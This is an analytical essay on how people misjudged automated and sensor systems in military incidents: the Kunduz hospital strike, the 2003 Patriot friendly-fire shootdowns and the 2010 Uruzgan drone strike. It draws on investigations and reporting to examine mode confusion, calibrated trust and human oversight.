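Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how he would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the autothrottle pushes the engines to take-off power, so if the pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, the throttles move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it. One of the other four included this step only because he thought it was standard procedure. Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The main sign was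 that some symbols vanished from a display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

These results show that experienced people can misunderstand a machine they use every day, and that routine work may never reveal the misunderstanding. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." But the pilots only described the abandoned take-off, and they might have reacted differently with the throttles moving under their hands. The researchers also had no comparison group flying the same route in an older cockpit, so they could not show that automation had made flying more dangerous overall. They accepted that it had made flights more precise and efficient.

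The official Loeb quoted wanted better training, saying, "We need to know how our equipment works." Training helps, but Sarter and Woods found that some pilots who could explain the autothrottle afterwards had not used that knowledge when they needed it. They therefore recommended practice in rare and difficult situations and changes to the machines. Designers could reduce the number of modes, signal a change by sound or touch when the user is busy looking at something else, and display a history of what the system has been doing.

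A stronger remedy is a forcing function, which stops the user from continuing until he has dealt with the problem. Sarter and Woods warned that a machine often can't tell what its user intends, so it may interrupt at the wrong moment. A restart is an easier case, since the receiver could come back on with a blank screen and make the user choose between his own position and a stored target. That would take a few seconds each time, but it would have kept the receiver from showing believable but wrong coordinates.

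### The gunship over Kunduz

The Taliban seized most of Kunduz in late September 2015. Doctors Without Borders (MSF), a medical charity, ran a trauma hospital there. On 29 September it sent the hospital's coordinates to US and NATO officials, and the US military entered them in its no-strike database. By the early hours of 3 October, US special forces in the city had been fighting for nearly five days. Their Afghan partners planned to clear a former intelligence headquarters, which they believed insurgents were occupying, and asked for air support.

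General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, summarised the military's investigation in his *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015). An AC-130 gunship took off 69 minutes early to help troops under attack elsewhere, so its crew left without a normal briefing or the no-strike information. Commanders then diverted it to Kunduz. On the way, an electronic fault stopped it from sending video or exchanging email. The crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles from the target area, where some of its targeting systems were less accurate.

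The air controller on the ground gave the crew the correct coordinates of the headquarters. When the crew entered them into the fire-control system, it pointed them to an open field more than 300 metres away. They could see that the field was not the target, so they looked for the closest large building, which was the hospital. It roughly matched the description of the headquarters that the Afghans had given.

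Sisk (2016), in *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'*, reports that the crew doubted the target, circling for more than an hour and repeatedly asking whether this was the right place. When they first asked about the large compound, the ground team took 15 seconds to say yes. The crew then saw nine unarmed people walking around, and the ground team told them that the Taliban controlled the compound and the people were hostile. When the crew finally asked the team to confirm that the target was the T-shaped building, the team replied, "You are clear to engage."

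Each of the controller's answers must have sounded to the crew like confirmation from someone who knew the target, but he could not see either building. He could only compare the crew's reports with a description he had received from the Afghans, and two large compounds in the same part of a city could both fit it. The Washington Times (2016), which reviewed the investigation files, reported that this was his first mission and that investigators called his description "vague".

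The crew had a chance to correct the mistake when the gunship returned to its original orbit, where the same coordinates led to the right building. The Washington Times reports that the TV sensor operator re-entered the coordinates and was looking at the real headquarters, but did not convince his crewmates that they had the wrong target. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* adds that the crew turned the weapons back to the hospital after talking with the ground team.

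Campbell said that the crew "remained fixated on the physical description" and did not rely on the coordinates. They may have distrusted the coordinates because the same ones had led them to an empty field earlier that night. They may not have realised that distance had caused that error and that they were no longer too far away. If so, this was algorithm aversion. Confirmation bias would also explain their behaviour, since the ground team had by then repeatedly assured them that they were looking at the target.

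### The checks that failed

A ground commander had emailed the no-strike list to the gunship, but it never arrived because of the electronic fault. The Washington Times points out that the sender could have used another channel to ask whether the crew had received it. The crew could then have heard the list by voice. The US officer in command on the ground had the correct coordinates of the headquarters but never asked the crew to compare them with those of the building they were circling.

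The last chance to prevent the attack came one minute before the crew opened fire, when they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram Airfield. The staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. Campbell attributed this partly to the loss of video and email, and partly to a belief that the troops needed immediate protection. He also said there was no single system for checking proposed targets against the list. A computer could have done this check almost instantly, so the force had too little automation at this point.

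The crew began firing at 2:08 a.m. and fired 211 shells over about half an hour. The hospital had 105 patients that night, according to The Intercept's *Searching for Ground Truth in the Kunduz Hospital Bombing* (2016). MSF staff reached US officials by about 2:20, but the message took some 17 minutes to have any effect. Campbell said the gunship had already stopped firing by the time commanders understood what was happening. Central Command later said the commander on the ground had halted the firing.

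The investigators counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders (2016) put the toll at 42, including 14 of its own staff, a figure that the US government did not independently verify.

Campbell called the attack an accident "caused primarily by human error". The charity's general director, Christopher Stokes, objected in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Rebuffs Calls for International Investigation* that nobody could dismiss it as individual error. Campbell's account partly supports Stokes, because it describes failures in the aircraft, on the ground and at Bagram. The military disciplined individuals but also changed its equipment. According to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), aircraft now carry the no-strike database from take-off. This would have got round the broken email link, but it would not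 by itself make anyone look up the target, and the staff at Bagram missed the match even though they had the list.

### Opposite mistakes about coordinates

A rule to trust the machine more would probably have saved the Kunduz hospital, because the sensors were pointing at the intended building before the attack. It would not have helped at Shawali Kowt, where the controller already trusted the coordinates on his screen. A rule to trust the machine less might have made him check them, but the crew over Kunduz were already relying on their own eyes instead of the coordinates. Experiments on reliance therefore have to count both accepting wrong output and rejecting correct output as mistakes.

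Requiring the people firing to see the target would not be enough either. Two nights before the bomb fell at Shawali Kowt, the Americans there marked Taliban positions for an AC-130 crew with infrared pointers, which the crew could see through night-vision goggles, so nobody had to read coordinates from a receiver. The crew over Kunduz could also see their target, but they had picked the wrong building.

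Comparing two sets of coordinates would have exposed either mistake. At Shawali Kowt, someone needed to compare the target's coordinates with the group's own position, and at Kunduz, the coordinates of the building in the gunsight with those the controller had sent. They could have done this without first deciding whether the person or the machine was more reliable, as long as they held fire until they had explained the result. The gunship crew at Kunduz had circled for more than an hour, so they had time to check.

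## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

On the Vincennes and over Kunduz, machines supplied readings and coordinates, and people decided what the target was. Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, automates more of the decision. Its computer classifies objects in the sky, and in one setting it fires unless a soldier stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members.

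### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a handbook chapter, the radar searches the sky and detects, classifies, identifies and tracks objects. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that the computers calculate each object's altitude, speed and path, then use these to distinguish aircraft from missiles and predict where a missile will land. The battery also sends IFF (identification friend or foe) queries. The crew see the computer's result for each object as a symbol on a screen.

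The control station is the only part of the battery staffed during a fight. Its two soldiers sit side by side and can select a symbol to get more information about the object it represents. A battalion command post, the Information and Coordination Central, directs several batteries and connects them to other forces.

Patriot has two firing modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. A 1987 US Army manual lists a separate choice between automatic and manual identification, so the computer may identify an object even when a soldier decides whether to fire at it.

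Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are harder to tell apart. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. An operator who sees the symbol for a ballistic missile has only seconds to override the system, according to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* (2004). Hawley complains that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which a person can influence an engagement.

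In 2003 the Patriot batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, noted that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at almost 18,000 feet, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

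The battery's screen had shown an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. They got no reply to their IFF query and fired in self-defence. The computer identified such missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria might miss an unexpected weapon, but this crew faced only Iraqi weapons.

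The board concluded that the Tornado had not replied because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had worked when ground crew checked it before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The air forces had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew had no reason to use it because they thought theirs was on.

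The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but it did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board considered the missing codes a contributory factor. Mode 1 would have helped only if the Tornado's Mode 1 equipment still worked, and a complete power failure would have disabled both modes.

Some of the battery's communications equipment was also still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. Missing equipment therefore contributed to the mistake, along with badly chosen software rules.

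The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley gives less than ten seconds in a 2007 report, but he may have been counting from a later moment, and the board's figure deserves more weight because the board had the flight data and the witnesses. Waiting a little longer would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer was likely to reclassify it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which discouraged waiting.

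American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The board's account explains more, because a failed transponder explains why the Tornado did not reply, but not why the rules allowed an aircraft to be classified as a missile on the basis of a descent and a missing reply.

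In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, McCarthy (2013) analysed the accident with a method for finding unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. The method suits this case because the Patriot software applied its criteria as written, the crew obeyed their rules of engagement, and the Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its return. But the planners who wrote those return procedures had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the arcs their missiles covered.

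Two days later, a US F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting him. He fired at the radar, thinking it belonged to an enemy missile system, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. CBS News dates this to 25 March, and MIT Technology Review reports that nobody was hurt. The warning was accurate, but it evidently did not identify whose radar it was. The pilot also had reason to be nervous, since many allied pilots considered Patriot more dangerous to them than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile, according to the historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted on the military blog Trench Art.

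### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had crews leave the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". According to Hawley, this was meant to give commanders a second look at each target.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala. Hawley writes that a Patriot unit reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

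If Hawley is right, this was mode confusion, and the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what the order would do in that mode. The same order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. The safeguard had moved the human decision from firing the missile to readying the launcher, and the director didn't realise he was making that decision when he gave the order.

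Central Command's account differs. According to its summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and told the command post, which also labelled it a missile. A second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that, according to the investigation, soldiers had violated standard launch procedures.

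Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, supports Hawley's version of the order in *Blue On Blue* (2004). His unnamed sources said that an officer told the battery to bring its launchers up, which set off an automated launch. There is less evidence about whether the missile track was a false target or a real jet misidentified as a missile. MIT Technology Review describes a theory from the MIT physicist Theodore Postol that combines the two. Batteries close together may have picked up each other's radar signals, producing false targets that the computers then matched to real aircraft. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators could not reconstruct the event accurately.

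The missiles were PAC-3s, a new type that carries its own radar seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. In Hawley's account, the seeker found no ballistic missile at the expected location and locked on to the F/A-18 instead. Postol thought there was a separate fault, because the missiles should have searched only a small area but made large course corrections to reach the aircraft.

The agreement between batteries was less reassuring than it seemed, because their radars ran the same software and may have suffered the same interference, so they could easily be wrong together. Radars are a more useful check on each other when their errors have unrelated causes. The theory of network-centric warfare held that sharing information improves its quality. The Tornado case supports this, since an isolated crew lacked information that could have corrected them. In the F/A-18 case, however, the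 network spread a false label and made people more confident in it.

Riggs's sources also describe crews who did not fire. About 100 miles to the south, a battery saw the other F/A-18's symbol change to that of a missile. It received orders to launch, but its officers had more time and waited to examine the flight data. The battery that had shot down White's aircraft could also have checked whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but it fired before anyone did. The next day, that battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but held back because they no longer trusted the system. These reports are anonymous, and 15 simultaneous missiles are easier to doubt than one. Still, they suggest that crews with the same equipment could reject a false symbol if they had time or a reason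 to be suspicious.

### Rare errors among 41,000 friendly flights

Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements in the war were fratricides. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls this 18% rate unacceptable and says it led the head of the Army's air-defence centre to request a study of the crews' performance. CBS News counts 12 engagements, three of them with friendly aircraft, apparently because it includes the F-16.

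The 18% figure is the share of Patriot engagements that were against friendly aircraft, so it depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If there had been 100 successful interceptions and the same two mistakes, the figure would have been 2%, but the same number of airmen would have died. Patriots shot down about one in 20,500 friendly flights.

The denominator for that second figure comes from the Defense Science Board, which counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. The coalition deployed up to 40 US and 22 allied Patriot units. The board concluded that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of failure could cause a fratricide.

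As a rough calculation, suppose that each of 60 units had one chance to misjudge each of 41,000 flights, for a total of 2.46 million chances. This total is only a placeholder, since no battery could see all of Iraq and one battery might observe the same flight many times. Suppose also that a unit wrongly classifies and fires on a friendly aircraft once in a million chances, which is an assumed rate. The expected number of friendly aircraft hit is then 2,460,000 × 1/1,000,000, or about 2.5. If the error rate were ten times lower, the chance of at least one fratricide would still be roughly one in five, provided that errors were independent. They probably weren't, because an aircraft with a broken transponder can't answer identification signals from any battery it passes.

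Crews also needed to know how often a missile symbol marked a real missile. The table uses three invented rates for mislabelling a friendly flight, on the assumption that the computer labels every enemy missile correctly. In the last column, the flights are the same but the enemy fires 900 missiles instead of nine.

| Assumed rate of friendly flights labelled as missiles | False missile symbols in 41,000 flights | Chance that a symbol is real, with 9 missiles | Chance that a symbol is real, with 900 missiles |
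|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 82 | 10% | 92% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 8.2 | 52% | 99% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.8 | 92% | 99.9% |

In the top row, the computer is right about 99.8% of friendly flights, yet nine out of ten missile symbols are false. With 900 missiles and the same error rate, nearly all the symbols are real. Operators with calibrated reliance would therefore trust the symbols only in the second case. The Defense Science Board made a similar criticism without the arithmetic. It found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which a heavy missile attack would require, and then sent them to a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

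The top row may be more accurate than the bottom one. Riggs reports that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared during the war, while Iraq fired few missiles at the coalition. CBS News writes that the computers usually corrected such mistakes automatically. Together, the software and the crews must have caught nearly all the errors before anyone fired.

Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times for *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the coalition controlled the air, so almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. He asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The crews thought they were shooting at missiles, and a ban on shooting at aircraft would not have protected an aircraft that the computer had labelled a missile. Much more restrictive rules of engagement would have helped, and Coyle said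 crews needed them if they could not tell aircraft from missiles.

### Soldiers as monitors

Hawley led the Army's study of why the crews had accepted the machine's output. He traced the problem to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. As the Army automated Patriot, the soldiers' job became supervising the system, but their training still consisted largely of what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" to entrust to crews with so little training.

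Hawley concluded from this that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A soldier who can stop a launch controls it only if he can recognise when he should. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines positive human control as deciding whether to shoot through conscious problem-solving, not by accepting the system's recommendation by default. By that standard, semi-automatic mode is also automatic in practice if the operator approves whatever the computer proposes.

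CBS News reports that the military confirmed friendly-fire problems with the Patriot in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, Patriots with simulated missiles would have shot down four F-16s flying together. Before the invasion, a battery in Jordan had trouble with false missile tracks, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs also saw a trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, explain that he could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. As a result, crews first encountered the false tracks in a war zone.

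The trust was also based partly on a false impression. In 1991, television pictures seemed to show Patriots destroying one Scud after another, and Hawley writes that this apparent success made the Army complacent about automatic mode. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation, told CBS News that the best evidence supported only two to four interceptions out of 44. Many of the other Patriots had exploded in the sky without hitting anything, which looked like success from the ground.

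Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, so it is hard to accuse him of hindsight. To study the 2003 shootdowns, he and his colleagues read investigation files, interviewed people and watched crews train. They did not run an experiment, so they could not measure how many mistakes better-trained crews would have made. Some crews also held their fire, which shows that the automation was not total in practice.

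He recommended that designers give crews a real part in engagements, with enough information and opportunity to intervene. He wanted trainers to use difficult cases with surprises, give feedback and teach soldiers when the system is likely to be wrong. He also recommended that the Army keep people in these jobs long enough to become experts. The Defense Science Board likewise called for more operator control, and for the software, displays and training to support it.

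Training can teach soldiers what a false track looks like, but it can't guarantee that they will be alert when one appears. People are bad at watching for rare events, and Major General Michael Vane, who had requested the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". By 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training for such work would be. He wrote that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

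### The case for automation

Hawley did not conclude that the Army should return to manual control. People cannot direct each step of intercepting a ballistic missile, because it arrives too fast and the interception requires too many calculations. If dozens arrive together, operators who insist on checking every one may let some through. He regarded trusting the system too little as the opposite of the Army's mistake.

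The Patriot system performed well against Iraqi missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Riggs reports that Army commanders credited one interception with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the system did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land.

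Without Patriot, the coalition might well have lost more than three people, so it is hard to argue that the system as a whole made things worse. But that does not excuse how the Army used it. Narrowing the criteria for anti-radiation missiles and loading the Mode 1 codes would not have weakened the defence against ballistic missiles. The F/A-18 is a harder case because the false symbol showed a ballistic missile, the threat that crews had the least time to check.

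After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved each engagement. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for that approval. The restriction ended the fratricides, and Patriots fired no more missiles in the war. It could also have kept them from intercepting a ballistic missile in time, but by luck Iraq launched no more that they needed to stop.

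### What the Army changed

The Army's first large attempt at a fix was a software upgrade, which it tested in 2006 along with a new command arrangement. A Fire Coordination Center at battalion level would decide whether to fire, instead of two soldiers in a van and their link to the command post. More people with a wider view might catch a mistake, if they could do so in the seconds available. Hawley found that fratricides, and the lost tracks and broken connections that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. He thought the crews' poor preparation had made the results harder to interpret. Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded system required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided.

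The Army made lasting changes. By 2017, according to Hawley, it had accepted that the system could be wrong and had added oversight of decisions to fire. The Air Force still held the authority to fire. Trainees were practising on incidents like those of 2003 and learning to question the computer's classifications. But their courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became fully proficient. Errors like those of 2003 kept occurring in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

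The British changes were more specific. The RAF's commander-in-chief recommended modifying the Tornado's cockpit warning so that it covered every kind of IFF failure, and checking after take-off that each aircraft's IFF was responding. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. Pilots who know their transponder has failed can at least follow the procedure for returning without it.

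It is unclear whether the American changes reduced the risk per flight. Successful interceptions in tests do not show that they did, because a test with only enemy missiles in the sky gives the system no friendly aircraft to misclassify. In its report for 2005, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulations with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

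## Hours of drone video before mistaken strikes: Uruzgan, 2010, and Kabul, 2021

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The Americans who watched a convoy in the Afghan province of Uruzgan in February 2010 had nearly four hours, and those who followed a white car through Kabul in August 2021 had eight. Both of these groups had live drone video and both attacks killed civilians, so haste can't be the whole explanation for such mistakes.

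Far more is public about the Uruzgan strike than about the Kabul strike. Major General Timothy McHale investigated Uruzgan for the US command in Afghanistan, and his file has about 2,000 pages and includes 57 interviews. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the drone crew's conversations, which the Los Angeles Times obtained through a freedom of information request. The main report on Kabul remains classified.

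### The convoy near Khod

At about 3 a.m. on 21 February 2010, helicopters landed a 12-man US Special Forces team and 50 Afghan police and soldiers near the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), part of an essay based on McHale's file, shows the force had good reason to expect an attack. Intercepted radio messages called on Taliban fighters to gather, and one told them to wait until the American aircraft had gone. Shortly before 5 a.m., the crew of an AC-130 gunship found three vehicles driving south, five or six kilometres from the nearest troops.

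The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) identifies them as Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, who were travelling together in the dark for safety. The air controller, who relayed the ground commander's orders to the aircraft, said at once that "those vehicles are bad", and added that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". The vehicles' presence in the area was their only connection to the intercepted messages.

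The controller first asked the gunship to fire in front of the vehicles to block them. The gunship's commander couldn't make out who was inside and suggested using a Predator drone, which had a better camera. Geographical Imaginations treats this suggestion as reluctance to fire without knowing whether women and children were present, whereas Holder sees it as a step towards justifying a heavier attack. Holder's reading fits the controller better than it fits the commander. The controller agreed to hold fire and look for proof because "we would really like to take out those trucks".

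The Predator's pilot, its sensor operator (who aimed the camera) and its mission intelligence coordinator were at an Air Force base in Nevada. Image analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat room. The coordinator read their messages to the crew, the pilot described the scene to the controller by radio, and the controller told the ground commander, who would decide whether to strike. Neither the controller nor the commander could see the video or the chat, because their team had left its portable video receiver behind as impractical for the mission.

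The video was also poor. A safety observer told McHale that they were "looking through a soda-straw". The sensor operator usually kept the camera on the leading pick-up, whose passengers were all male, while the women and children were in the other two vehicles. The analysts' supervisor in Florida doubled the staff at every position, but the extra staff saw the same narrow picture. The crew, who could recognise cars more easily than they could tell who was in them, talked at length about whether one vehicle was a Chevrolet, a Ford, a Jeep or a Toyota.

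### How reports of children lost their force

The table compares some of the analysts' messages with what the pilot told the controller. It is based on Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which quotes the chat log and the radio transcript.

| Local time | What the analysts wrote | What the pilot told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36–05:38 | At least one child was near an SUV, helping men load it. Then: two children were at the SUV. | There were "two possible children" in the SUV and a possible rifle in the pick-up. |
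| 05:40–05:41 | A man had helped a child into the back of the SUV. | The crew had seen the "potential use of human shields". |
| From 07:10 | The vehicles seemed to be "evading the area" and were too far from the troops to be flanking them. | He did not pass on this assessment. |

An intelligence sergeant later read McHale the early messages about children from the log, and none contained the word "possible". The pilot explained that he added "possible" when the crew were unsure of something the analysts had reported. That rule might have been sensible if he had applied it to everything, but he had just complained that the analysts were quick to report children and slow to report rifles. The sensor operator had sworn at the first report and said he didn't think children would be out at that hour.

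The phrase "human shields" came from what the crew took to be a scuffle at the back of the pick-up. This may or may not have been the event that the analysts described as a man helping a child. The pilot used the phrase on the radio without first asking the analysts. It suggested that the men were fighters holding the others against their will.

At 07:38 the pilot reported 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether he meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed that they were about 12, the pilot told the controller "early teens", and the analysts agreed to "adolescents" before reducing the number to one. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous". Holder points out that people changed how they described the scene during these two minutes although nothing there had changed.

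This exchange was about whether the children could count as fighters. Nobody asked what their presence implied about everyone else in the convoy, although men on their way to attack American troops are much less likely to bring children than a travelling family is. The change from "children" to "adolescents" hid that clue from the ground commander.

The analysts' view of the route never reached him either. At about 06:50 two American jets flew over the area, and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The controller wondered whether they were leaving or trying to attack from the side. When the lead analyst wrote that they were leaving, the coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell. One of her colleagues later complained that the crew's "desire to engage targets gets in the way".

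The pilot told McHale that treating the move as possible flanking was "the most conservative call", because it kept the troops safe. If he missed a real attack, Americans might die, and he could hear their controller on the radio. But the ground commander already feared an attack and most needed the opposite assessment from the people who could see the road.

### Missing weapons as evidence of hidden weapons

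The ground commander needed evidence that the people in the convoy intended to use force before he could attack in self-defence. The crew and the controller looked mainly for weapons. They called finding weapons "positive identification", although in the rules of engagement the term meant reasonable certainty that a target was a legitimate military one. According to Holder, McHale criticised this misuse.

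The infrared camera showed cold patches on some of the men's chests. The pilot said that Afghans had started wrapping things in their clothes so that nobody could identify them. When the passengers got out without rifles, the crew guessed that they had left them in the vehicles. When no mortar appeared, the crew suggested that people might be sitting on the tubes.

The pilot first told McHale that the crew had seen long cylindrical objects about 200 times. He then spoke of about 30 weapons, and finally of one or two that the analysts had definitely identified. McHale's report lists three positive identifications in more than three and a half hours, perhaps of the same weapon each time. Holder reports that the passengers had carried no weapons. A few rifles would not have proved much, because many Afghan civilians owned them.

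The crew also treated ordinary behaviour as suspicious. The passengers stopped to pray at dawn, and the sensor operator took that as a sign of the Taliban. Some men stood guard during stops, as travellers in Taliban territory might well do, and the crew reported them as lookouts. The ground commander testified that every intercepted message had matched a movement of the convoy, but the intercepts didn't show where the speakers were.

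All this looks like confirmation bias, but the crew's suspicion did not start with the video. The radio threats were real, and Afghan soldiers at Khod had said that nobody drove down from that direction at night with headlights on. Holder instead attributes the crew's behaviour to their job, which was to find enough evidence to permit a strike. They did that job, so they never discussed the possibility that the passengers were ordinary travellers.

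If he is right, someone needs the separate job of looking for signs that the people on the screen are civilians, because telling crews to keep an open mind isn't enough. The analysts in Florida came close to doing this job, but they could only type suggestions to a crew with other priorities.

### A lawyer's advice that did not reach the ground

Staff at the Special Forces headquarters at Kandahar were also watching. A captain three weeks into the post ran the night shift, normally following eight to ten operations at once. His more senior colleagues were asleep, and he saw no reason to wake them. McHale called his work "a pretty passive kind of watching" and noted that most of the night staff had much less experience than the day staff.

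The day captain took over at 07:35 and fetched a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan saw no sign of a hostile act or hostile intent in the video. He also thought that a child the analysts could recognise in such a blurred picture must be quite young. He advised against an airstrike, and the headquarters agreed to send helicopters to stop the vehicles so troops could search them.

The ground commander didn't know about any of this. To reach him, the headquarters had to send a chat message to the Predator crew. The crew's pilot would then radio the controller, who would ask the commander to switch on his satellite phone. The commander insisted that between 08:20 and 08:30 he had told Kandahar he was about to authorise an attack. The day captain insisted that his staff would have stopped it if they had known. McHale's team couldn't establish who was right because the logs it received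 of the commander's reports ended at 06:50.

Colonel Gus Benton, a more senior officer who commanded Special Forces from Bagram, looked at the same video as Cowan and reached the opposite conclusion. He walked into his operations room and asked, "Have we dropped?" He believed the convoy was getting closer to Khod and pressed Kandahar for a strike. McHale's team pointed out that an icon on the video showed the vehicles' direction, and Benton admitted he had missed it. His pressure doesn't seem to have caused the attack, because the ground commander didn't know about his conversation with Kandahar either.

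By then the commander had heard new radio messages calling fighters together, and his outposts had seen women and children leaving nearby villages. He took their departure as a sign of an imminent attack and concluded that the convoy was about to complete an encirclement.

### The strike and McHale's findings

At about 08:45, two Kiowa helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. The Predator crew were puzzled when the survivors did not try to run. Within six minutes someone reported women in the wreckage, and within 25 minutes someone identified children. Before the strike, the convoy had been driving away from Khod for nearly two hours. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) puts the convoy seven miles from the ground commander, a member of McHale's team said 15 kilometres, and Holder gives 21 kilometres from the village. By any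 of these figures, the convoy was much farther away than when the gunship's crew first saw it.

U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) lists up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Holder reports that village elders identified 23 dead, while U.S. military investigators could confirm only 15 or 16.

McHale credited the ground commander with "tactical patience" but found that he didn't clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. McHale blamed inaccurate reporting by the drone crew, who had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed the command posts for failing to analyse the situation and give the commander the evidence he needed. He thought the analysts' assessments could have prevented the strike if the crew had passed them on.

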